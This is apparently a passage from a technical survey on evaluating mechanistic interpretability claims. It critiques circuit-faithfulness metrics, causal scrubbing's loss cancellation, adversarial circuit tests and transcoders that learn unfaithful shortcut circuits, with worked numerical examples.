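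Work on circuits has the same problem. Mueller and colleagues point out that people use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help a network do a task, while others want to find every component that affects its performance, including those that make it worse. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a separate measure for each goal.

Both measures evaluate a method for finding circuits, not a single circuit. The method ranks the network's connections by importance, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the connections, then

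CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so its best value is 0, and it penalizes overshoot as much as shortfall. A CPR of 1 doesn't mean that the circuits match the model. If faithfulness were 150% for half the range of circuit sizes and 50% for the other half, CPR would be 1 but CMD would be 0.5.

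Neither measure has an upper limit. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, wanted a more stable score for circuits that explain a network's answer to a single prompt. They proposed

score = 1 − min( |*m*(model) − *m*(circuit)| / |*m*(model) − *m*(altered prompt)|, 1 )

where *m* is again a measure of performance, and *m*(altered prompt) is the intact model's performance after the researchers remove the key information from the prompt. The score is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the model and falls equally fast on either side, down to a minimum of 0.

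Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead cap faithfulness at 1, so overshoot brings neither credit nor a penalty. They also average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

The table compares how a single circuit counts under each approach:

| Faithfulness | Towards CPR | Towards CMD (0 is best) | Symmetric score | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
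| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 133% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 250% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

CPR and the capped score are poor choices for judging whether a hypothesis is right. CPR is highest for the circuit that scores furthest above the model, and the cap gives a circuit that omits a harmful component the same score as one that matches the model exactly. CMD and the symmetric score measure the discrepancy but not its direction. A researcher who sees 0.67 would still need the raw percentage to know whether to look for a missing helpful component or a missing harmful one.

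The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues plot two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. One rises with the smallest circuits, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then rises above 100%. The late curve has the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06). The early curve does better on their own score (0.76 against 0.59), though as much because of the extra weight on small circuits as because of the cap.

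### Published scores above 100%

Scores far above 100% are common on the benchmark. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM, a method that estimates the importance of connections while allowing for components that compensate for one another. Its CPR averaged 2.13 over eleven combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in the language model Gemma-2 2B, GIM scored 3.54 and an earlier method, EAP-IG-inputs, scored 3.20. Since the full network's faithfulness is always 100%, some of GIM's circuits on this task must have had a faithfulness above 354%.

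These circuits most likely exceed 100 per cent because they omit harmful connections. To compute CPR, researchers rank connections by their signed effect, so the harmful ones come last. To compute CMD, they rank connections by the size of the effect regardless of sign, so strongly harmful ones enter early. With that ranking, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of only 0.04 for EAP-IG-inputs on the same model and task. The two scores must come from different circuits, because CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1 for the same circuits, which here is 2.20. Including the harmful connections early apparently removes almost all of the overshoot.

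One objection to CMD is that it penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. Suppose three components contribute +3, +1 and −2 to a network's margin, for a total of 2, and a method estimates all three correctly. If we add them in signed order, from highest to lowest, the circuit's faithfulness goes from 150% to 200% to 100%. If we add them in order of absolute size, largest first, it goes from 150% to 50% to 100%. The average distance from 100% is 50 percentage points for the signed order and 33 for the order of absolute size. The signed order looks worse, although it uses the signs of the method's estimates as well as their sizes.

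Ranking components by size for CMD partly answers this objection, because a method then gets credit for finding a harmful component, though not for identifying it as harmful. Edin and colleagues found that GIM clearly outperformed EAP-IG on CPR but only roughly matched it on CMD. They suggested that GIM may be better at telling positive effects from negative ones, an advantage that CMD would not measure.

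The objection may also apply to Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison of their own method with MAttr, a rival that learns which components to keep while patching all the others. MAttr had the higher CPR on the benchmark, mostly because of overshoot. Its average CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was about 0.92, against 0.24 for their method. As a rough comparison, random sets of connections had a CMD of around 0.7 in tests by Mueller and colleagues. But a ranking that leaves harmful components until last would also have a high CMD, and it could be very useful to someone who wants to know what helps the network, so it would be strange to conclude that MAttr is worse than chance at finding important components.

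That defence works for a ranking, but not for a hypothesis about how the network produces its behaviour. Someone who proposes a circuit with a faithfulness of 354% as the mechanism has left out whatever lowers the full network's performance. The overshoot doesn't count against the much weaker claim that these components help.

A circuit can score above 100% even when it performs worse than the model. Wu and Barez give an example in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, answers a multiple-choice question about marketing. They measure performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model scored 0.17 and the circuit 0.09. The baseline, which is the model's score when the question is replaced with a generic request to pick the most likely option, was 0.39. Because the baseline was higher than the model's score on the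 real question, the scale was reversed, and the circuit's lower score gave it a faithfulness of 132%. Its symmetric score was 0.68.

In another of their examples, a circuit with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections had a faithfulness of 215%. The model scored −0.04 on the question, the baseline −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The percentage is large mainly because the model and the baseline are only 0.12 apart. The circuit also favours the correct option, while the model slightly disfavours it, so the circuit fails to explain the model's answer, and its symmetric score is 0.

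## Errors that cancel across inputs

The swaps can change a model's outputs without changing its average loss, if they lower the loss on some inputs by as much as they raise it on others. This *cancellation* happens between inputs, whereas the offsetting components described earlier balance within one forward pass and can leave the output unchanged. Inferring that a hypothesis is right from its high score therefore also requires assuming that equal average losses mean equal outputs.

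### Two synthetic examples

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tests the method on small hand-built programs whose true mechanisms are known. In its simplest example of cancellation, the input is two bits, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, but according to the hypothesis it returns the second. The loss is the absolute difference between output and label.

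| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's loss | Output after the swaps | Average scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis permits any replacement with the same second bit, so the first bit becomes random and the output changes in half of the runs. The average loss is still 0.5 (Scheurer and colleagues measured 0.51 over 10,000 draws).

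They describe this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the percentage is undefined. The model does no better than chance, so its loss is 0.5 with or without shuffled labels, and the formula gives 0/0. The true hypothesis and the hypothesis that neither bit matters also have a scrubbed loss of 0.5. The example shows that average loss can stay the same while half of the outputs change, but it isn't a case of a wrong hypothesis with a high score.

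Their other example is such a case. Each input is a list of three digits from 0 to 9 followed by a final element that is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the whole list. The model adds up the list correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the final element is irrelevant, which lets causal scrubbing replace it at random:

- In half of the runs, the new element equals the old one and the error is still 2.
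- In a quarter, a −1 replaces a 1. The sum falls by 2, which exactly corrects the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter, a 1 replaces a −1, and the error is 4.

The average loss is still 2. The shuffled-label loss is 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss, even though half of its outputs now differ from the model's by 2.

### Why the choice of loss matters

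If the same experiment uses squared error, the model's loss is 4. The scrubbed loss is 4 in half of the runs, 0 in a quarter and 16 in a quarter, for an average of 6. The shuffled-label loss is about 55.5, so the hypothesis recovers (55.5 − 6) / (55.5 − 4), or about 96%. The omission now lowers the percentage recovered, but many researchers would still take 96% as a sign that the hypothesis was basically right.

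Suppose the model's error is *e*, and the swaps are equally likely to add *d* or subtract it. The average squared error becomes

½(*e* + *d*)² + ½(*e* − *d*)² = *e*² + *d*²

which is always higher than before. The average absolute error stays at |*e*| as long as *d* is no larger than |*e*|, because every unit lost in one direction is a unit gained in the other. In the example, the model's offset of 2 is just large enough to cover changes of 2. If the model added only 1, the absolute error would rise from 1 to 1.5 after the swaps, and if it added nothing, the error would rise from 0 to 1. The false hypothesis gets a perfect score only because the model is wrong by so much.

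Using squared error doesn't always prevent cancellation. It reveals changes that are unrelated to the model's existing errors, but in the XOR example a swap can only correct a wrong output or make a correct one wrong. Every error there is 0 or 1, so squaring makes no difference and the cancellation is still complete.

### A limit on hidden damage

For many losses, the model's own loss limits how much damage cancellation can hide. On each run, call any reduction in the loss a gain and any increase a harm. Averaging over all the runs,

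scrubbed loss − model loss = average harm − average gain

If a hypothesis recovers exactly 100%, the left side is zero, so the average harm equals the average gain. If the loss can't fall below zero, the gain on an input can't be larger than the model's loss on that input. Therefore

average harm = average gain ≤ model loss

The average harm is 0.25 in the XOR example, where the limit is 0.5, and 0.5 in the sum example, where the limit is 2. When the score is below 100%, the limit is the scrubbed loss instead, because the harm on an input can't exceed its loss after the swaps.

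Errors can cancel almost no harm when a model is nearly perfect. The intact parenthesis classifier has a loss of 0.0003, so if a hypothesis recovered exactly 100% of the loss, gains on some inputs could offset an average harm of at most 0.0003. Scheurer and colleagues also tested a program that adds four digits in a fixed order without error. Its loss is zero, so no gain could offset the harm from a wrong hypothesis. They tried all 24 possible orders, and the scrubbed loss rose as the order became more wrong. The only harmless change was to swap the two digits that the program adds first.

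The limit on hidden harm is much looser for language models on ordinary text, because much of the text is unpredictable and even a good model has a substantial loss. The hidden harm need not reach this limit, and random swaps will seldom improve a good prediction. But even a low limit applies only to the average, and the harm may fall on a few inputs. For a model with an average loss of 0.02, cancellation could in principle hide a harm of 2 on 1% of inputs, which would cut the probability of the right answer on those inputs by a factor of about seven.

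When researchers measure performance by logit difference, as they often do for circuits, gains on some inputs can offset any loss on others, because the margin has no upper limit. Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on every input, and a circuit has a margin of 13 on half of them and −7 on the other half. The average is still 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100% if the fully ablated model has a margin of zero. But the circuit gives the wrong answer on half of the inputs. Log loss would rise from 0.05 to about 3.5, because the model's loss was already close to zero and the extra margin on the good inputs could barely lower it.

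### Comparing losses or comparing outputs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the discussion under their post, a commenter proposed averaging the absolute change in loss on each input, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. This average is 0.5 for the XOR example and 1 for the sum example, while the difference between the average losses is zero in both.

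A model's outputs can change even when its loss on every input stays the same. If every label is 0 and the swaps turn sin(*x*) into −sin(*x*), the squared error is the same at every point. In a language model, probability can also shift from one wrong token to another without affecting the loss.

Other commenters therefore suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own outputs, either by measuring the divergence between the two distributions or by using the original outputs as the labels. The intact model then has zero loss by definition, so no harm can be hidden and errors can't cancel across inputs. In the sum example, the average distance from the original output is 1.

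In the earlier example that a reader raised with Redwood Research, the swaps turn sin(*x*) into cos(*x*) and every label is 0. The mean squared error over a full cycle is 0.5 before and after the swaps, even though the mean squared distance between the two outputs is 1, twice the model's loss. Loss recovered is undefined here too, because shuffling identical labels doesn't change the loss.

Redwood's first reply to the reader was that the measure has to fit the question. If the goal is to explain why the network approximates sin(*x*), researchers should measure its distance from sin(*x*). If they measure its distance from the labels, they are asking why it does as badly as it does on this data, and cos(*x*) does equally badly. The reader answered that someone studying an opaque network doesn't know it computes sin(*x*), so they can't choose the measure that way, but can always compare the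 scrubbed outputs with the originals.

The reader seems to be right on this point. Redwood's reply shows that explaining average loss can be a legitimate goal, but a researcher who wants to know what function the network computes can't rely on average loss.

The more serious objection is that matching outputs requires a hypothesis to explain noise. Redwood's extreme case is a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting but still has definite outputs. The toy network with interference in the previous section is a more realistic case. If the interference has variance *s*², replacing it with interference from another input moves the output by 2*s*² in mean squared distance, so the true hypothesis scores badly. A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' post added that a heuristic can fire on some inputs without affecting average performance. Someone who wants to predict whether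 a model's success will carry over to new data may not need to explain that heuristic. The question seems unsettled even within the original team, since another commenter described the appendix's section on metrics as "rather controversial even among the authors".

Checking whether the changes follow a pattern can help show whether they are noise. In the sum example, the swaps lower the average error from 2 to 1 on inputs that end in 1 and raise it to 3 on inputs that end in −1. Noise would not split so neatly by a feature that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If no pattern turns up, it is more reasonable to treat the remaining distance as noise, although there may be a pattern that nobody thought to look for.

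### Choosing the worst swaps

Causal scrubbing averages over random swaps, but a true hypothesis should hold under any swap it permits. One of the method's developers suggested testing a hypothesis with the set of permitted swaps that makes it look worst. In his version, an opponent can forbid some of the swaps, and the algorithm draws at random from the rest.

This would not expose the error in the sum example. No matter how the opponent narrows the choice, random draws only shuffle the final elements among the inputs, so increases and decreases stay equally common and the average error remains 2. Another commenter proposed a stricter version that picks the single worst replacement. If the final element always becomes 1, the error is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, so the average rises to 3 and loss recovered falls to 75%.

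One participant pointed out that the stricter test gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. It can also reject a true hypothesis in a noisy network, because the opponent could choose the most damaging noise every time.

### The worst inputs for three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They tested the indirect-object and *greater-than* circuits in GPT-2 small and the *docstring* circuit in a four-layer attention-only model. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts the next function parameter in the documentation of Python code.

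Each circuit was tested on a million pairs of prompts. One prompt was the input, and the other supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measured how far the circuit's output was from the model's. In the main experiment, any prompt could supply the replacement activations. In a milder experiment, the two prompts matched as they had in the original datasets, so an indirect-object sentence received activations from a sentence with the same place and object.

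| Circuit | Replacement prompt | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

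The two researchers defend the freer pairing because nothing in the published account of the indirect-object circuit depends on the place or the object, so replacing them should do no harm. That is a fair reading of the account, but the results test it less directly than they appear to. Wang and colleagues had set out to explain how the model chooses between two names, while the divergence covers the whole vocabulary. In most of the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice was "them", not the wrong name.

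The matched results are harder to dismiss because they include errors in the choice between names that the circuit is supposed to explain. In all ten of the worst cases that the paper lists for them, the full model correctly favoured the indirect object and the circuit favoured the repeated name, usually by a wide margin. In one ordinary sentence, Brandon and Rachel had fun at a store, and Rachel gave a basketball to someone. The full model answered "Brandon" and the circuit answered "Rachel".

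The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Those two objects appear in six of the ten worst cases with free pairing, but the other four involve a basketball, so romantic contexts can't be the whole explanation. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word was not in the input.

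The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases with free pairing. Most of these cases combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a replacement prompt whose year ended in 01, which leaves nearly all endings valid. The researchers could have predicted that these pairs would be difficult, and the difficulty isn't evidence that the circuit is missing a component.

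### How far testing can go

Searching through samples can put an upper bound on how common bad inputs are, but it can't establish the true maximum error, because a worse input may always lie outside the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a much smaller margin takes 31,236 samples.

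For small networks, researchers can prove that a circuit closely matches the full network instead of checking a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a circuit to the full network so both receive the same input. They use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance everywhere in a continuous region around given inputs. For four image datasets, they built circuits either by checking agreement on samples or by requiring a proof at each step. The sample-based circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so in every case by construction, and were slightly larger.

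Finding a circuit on the CIFAR-10 image dataset took about 50 minutes with proofs and a quarter of a second without them. Current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only the chosen region and the particular replacement values used for the rest of the network.

For language models, researchers still mostly average the divergence over a sample of prompts. A divergence can't be negative, so a good match on one prompt can't cancel a bad match on another, but the wrong circuit can still have the lower average. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automatic discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower average divergence gave the model's own answer, right or wrong, less often on new prompts.

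The two measures disagree partly because a circuit can change the model's answer with little divergence, or diverge a lot without changing the answer. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a circuit reverses them, the answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the model gives its answer 99% and the circuit gives it 70%, the answer is the same but the divergence is 0.31. Some of the disagreements are therefore between two reasonable standards, but others seem too large to explain this way. The same paper also tested variants of the published greater-than circuit, made by exchanging some of its connections for others outside it. With the excluded connections set to zero, the variant with the lower average divergence had the worse score for correct year endings in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, its score was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the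 other variant's.

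## Different algorithms with the same input-output behaviour

A hypothesis can also match the network's output on every input and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Comparing outputs one input at a time exposes errors that cancel in the average, but it can't detect this mistake because the outputs are identical.

Two functions are extensionally equal if they give the same output on every input in a dataset, even if they compute it differently. For example, mergesort and quicksort always return the same sorted list, but they go through different intermediate lists. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each side. Scheurer and colleagues call two functions *intensionally* equivalent if they also work the same way internally.

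Whether two algorithms have the same input-output behaviour also depends on the dataset. A program that adds and a table of the 100 possible sums of two digits agree on every pair of digits, but only the program can add 12 and 5. Two mechanisms that behave identically on the test dataset may therefore behave very differently on other inputs. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should reassure us only as much as we would be reassured by the most malicious implementation consistent with it.

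### Hypotheses with too little detail to fail

The single-node hypothesis that the whole network computes the correct label scores 100%. A lookup table passes an even stricter test. Suppose the hypothesis has one node, a table of the network's own answer to each input. Causal scrubbing can then swap two inputs only if the network gives both the same answer, so neither the output nor the loss changes on any input. The table doesn't explain how the network gets its answers, and it doesn't predict the network's answers to unlisted inputs.

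Redwood Research acknowledges that its rules permit this rewrite, and an even more trivial one for a perfect model. The function that researchers explain with causal scrubbing includes the loss calculation. If the model never makes a mistake, that function is zero on every input, and researchers may replace all of it with the constant 0. Redwood responds that causal scrubbing is meant to check a given interpretation, not to ensure that it is mechanistic. This seems fair, but it means a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis specifies.

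Scheurer and colleagues give a less obvious example. Their program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and outputs whether 1/*x*₀ < 1/*x*₁. The hypothesis is that it outputs whether *x*₀ > *x*₁. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, and the scrubbed loss over 10,000 draws was zero.

The hypothesis is strictly true, because a node in the interpretation graph can stand for a group of computations, and this group does compute whether *x*₀ > *x*₁. It is wrong only as an account of the steps, since the program never compares the digits directly. Scheurer and colleagues found this distinction easy to miss in practice when there is an obvious algorithm. The distinction would matter if someone ran the program on negative numbers. For −1 and 2, the program outputs "true" because −1 is less than ½, even though −1 is not greater than 2.

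### Naming the internal steps

Causal scrubbing did much better in Scheurer and colleagues' addition experiment. The program adds the first two digits, then the third, then the fourth. All 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions gave the correct sum, but causal scrubbing rejected nearly all the wrong orders.

Causal scrubbing could reject these hypotheses because they specify the intermediate totals. Suppose the hypothesis is that the program adds the last two digits first. On the input 4, 9, 6, 1, those digits add up to 7, so causal scrubbing may replace the program's first total with the one from any input whose last two digits also add up to 7, such as 2, 3, 5, 2. But the program actually adds the first two digits first, so its first total changes from 13 to 5, and this swap alone changes the answer by 8.

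One of the developers of causal scrubbing made the same point about sorting in the discussion under the post. If a hypothesis divides quicksort into several nodes and the network really uses mergesort, the swaps will damage its performance. Suppose the network is sorting 3, 1, 4, 2, and one node contains the sorted first half, 1, 3. The hypothesis is that this node contains the numbers smaller than the first element, 1 and 2. The list 3, 4, 1, 2 has the same smaller numbers, so the hypothesis permits swapping in the node's value from that list, which is 3, 4. Merging this with the sorted second half of the original list, 2, 4, gives 2, 3, 4, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4.

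A hypothesis that names the intermediate steps does not always identify the algorithm. If we split the comparison hypothesis into three nodes, one for each digit and one for the comparison, its scrubbed loss would still be zero. Causal scrubbing would not distinguish a digit from its reciprocal, because both divide the inputs into the same groups and so lead to the same swaps. Naming the steps also leaves open how the network computes each one. For example, a hypothesis with a node for every merge in mergesort does not specify how the network merges two lists.

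### How the induction-head score rose from 35% to 86%

More detailed hypotheses are easier to reject, so researchers can often raise a score by claiming less. *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (Redwood Research, 2022) includes both real corrections and changes that only made the test easier.

Induction heads help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the text now ends in "Durs", they raise the probability of "ley". An attention head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each earlier one, then attends to the positions whose keys match the query and copies information, the *values*, from them. In the standard account, a *previous-token head* in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head in the next layer attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the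 token at that position.

Redwood tested this account on a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. In the first version of the hypothesis, the queries and values came only from the *embeddings*, the model's initial representations of the tokens, and the keys came only from the previous-token head. Redwood then allowed information to reach the induction heads in other ways. It tested queries, keys and values separately and then all together:

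| Information that can reach the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three positions, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads run intact, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
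| Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token, for queries; no heads run intact | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

These percentages have a different zero point from the parenthesis scores. 0% is the loss when the induction heads' outputs come from another text (0.213), and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160). The first hypothesis therefore had a loss of about 0.194. If Redwood had instead set 0% at the loss with shuffled labels, and that loss had been 5, for example, the same hypothesis would have scored over 99%.

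Including the other first-layer heads corrected a mistake. These heads often attend partly to their own position, which changes a token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads evidently use the changed version. The attention patterns still came from another text, so the new claim could have failed. The three-position window corrected another mistake, since the model seems to use more than one token to identify a repeated sequence. Redwood tried other sets of positions and found that the last three were the smallest set that produced nearly all of the effect.

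The increase from 76% to 91% is much less informative. Redwood ran four first-layer heads intact wherever they fed into the queries and keys, which removed swaps without adding any claim about what those heads do. Redwood was happy with the score but thought the hypothesis wasn't specific enough.

The hypothesis in the last row restores an earlier claim. Three of the four heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to the current one. Redwood therefore split each head's output into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and the remainder. It kept the first part and took the remainder from another text. The score for queries fell only from 98% to 97%. Most of the drop to 86% presumably came from the keys, which Redwood returned to their earlier version.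 The 86% hypothesis seems to me the better explanation, despite its lower score.

Redwood later raised the score to 89% by distinguishing positions where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or a curly quotation mark. Redwood called this version "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats different kinds of unusual behaviour as interchangeable.

Even the 86% is mostly evidence about where information travels. In these experiments, the nodes of the interpretation graph repeat the network's own values, so the hypotheses specify which paths matter but very little about what the heads compute.

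Redwood prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but has no settled way to reward them. One tentative idea is to limit how much randomness each hypothesis can remove from the swaps. Running four heads intact would count toward that limit, so researchers would have to prioritise the distinctions that matter most.

### Features that usually occur together

A detailed hypothesis can also name the wrong feature and still score well if that feature is closely correlated with the right one. Suppose that a node computes feature A but the hypothesis is that it computes feature B. Each is true of half of the inputs, and they disagree on a proportion *q* of the inputs, split evenly between those where B is true and those where it is false. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random input that has the same value of B. The value of A changes only if A and B agree on one of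 these inputs and disagree on the other, so

probability that A changes = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

If the features agree on 99% of inputs, A changes in 1.98% of swaps. To turn this into a score, suppose A is also the correct label, the network always gets it right, and every wrong answer adds the same amount to the loss. Shuffling the labels would make half of the answers wrong, which gives

loss recovered = 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) / 0.5 = (1 − 2*q*)²

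The wrong feature recovers 96% of the loss. If it agreed with the correct feature on 90% of inputs, it would recover 64%. If the two always agree, it recovers 100%, and testing more samples from the same data can't reveal the mistake. It also recovers 100% if they always disagree, because a feature and its opposite divide the inputs into the same two groups.

New data can separate the features. If A and B agree on only half of the new inputs, half of the swaps change A, and loss recovered falls to zero. The hypothesis was just as wrong when it scored 96%, since the network hasn't changed.

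The error can be even harder to see if B is the label. A network might distinguish photos of cows from photos of camels by checking for grass, which is in 99% of the cow photos and 1% of the camel photos. If the hypothesis is that it recognises the animals, causal scrubbing swaps photos of the same animal, so the average loss stays the same and the hypothesis scores 100%. On new photos with grass behind half of the cows and half of the camels, the network would be right only half of the time, and this fall in accuracy would expose the error. Running causal scrubbing again on those photos wouldn't help, since the network does no better than chance on them and loss recovered is undefined.

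The first version of the claim about heads 1.0 and 2.0 in the parenthesis classifier scored well even though it named a feature that was only closely related to the correct one. Redwood Research notes that this is a common way for hypotheses to be partly correct, and that how much the error matters depends on the kind of reliability someone needs.

Causal scrubbing only uses inputs from the dataset, so researchers can't always find the data they need to separate two features. Redwood's example is a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large web dataset probably contains only one such text, so researchers would have to write new texts with the same property to swap it with.

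### Replacement layers that compute the same thing differently

Some interpretability tools automatically search for a simpler mechanism, and they can find one that the network doesn't use. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a *transcoder* to imitate an MLP layer, then trace circuits through the transcoder instead of the layer. The transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input using a larger set of units, called *features*. Training only rewards it for matching the layer's output and keeping few features active at once, so it may compute that output by a different procedure.

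Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. The layer, from a short note published by the AI company Anthropic, takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these two features for each number. He then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

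*p* · ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

This feature is a shortcut that recognises *p* and outputs *p*. The ordinary mechanism needs three active features for *p* and the shortcut needs only one, so the penalty on active features favours the shortcut. Whether it appears depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and how strong the penalty is. The layer treats *p* like any other input, so the shortcut describes it poorly, though it would be a good description of a layer that had memorised *p*.

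The shortcut and the original layer respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose λ = 1 and *b* = 2, and no other feature is active. The shortcut correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, …) on *p*. If we reduce the first number in the input to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), but the shortcut outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, whereas each of the shortcut's first three outputs depends on all three corresponding inputs.

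The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian and the original layer's:

‖*J*(original) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation, so he estimates the difference by multiplying both by random vectors. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

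Olah asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and he describes two problems with the remedy. A transcoder might learn barely active features with large weights, which would change its Jacobian without adding much to the penalty for active features. A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include them even when they are irrelevant to the input.

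A transcoder for a single layer also can't differ very much from the network's own algorithm, because it has to match the network's state after that layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. *Cross-layer transcoders* have more freedom, since a feature that reads from one layer can write to all the later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests cross-layer transcoders on a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its eight working first-layer features together acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for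 which the answer is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. *Per-layer transcoders*, whose features write only to their own layer's output, also reproduced every output, but they kept the network's two steps.

The penalty on active features again explains this. Once a first-layer feature is active, writing its result to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature in a later layer adds much more.

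In a comment on the team's online post about this work, a reader asked for a test on inputs other than the 16, and said that an unfaithful circuit only matters if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods, and testing new inputs would never distinguish them. The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but not for someone who wants to edit the network. Ablating the neuron in the second layer destroys the answer, even though that layer does nothing in the transcoder's circuit.

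The evidence from language models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders, which the team also trained jointly across all layers, had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model completes the text of a software licence purely from memory, whereas the per-layer transcoders suggested that it uses general grammatical mechanisms with a small memorised correction. The team concedes that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer explanation could be the right one.

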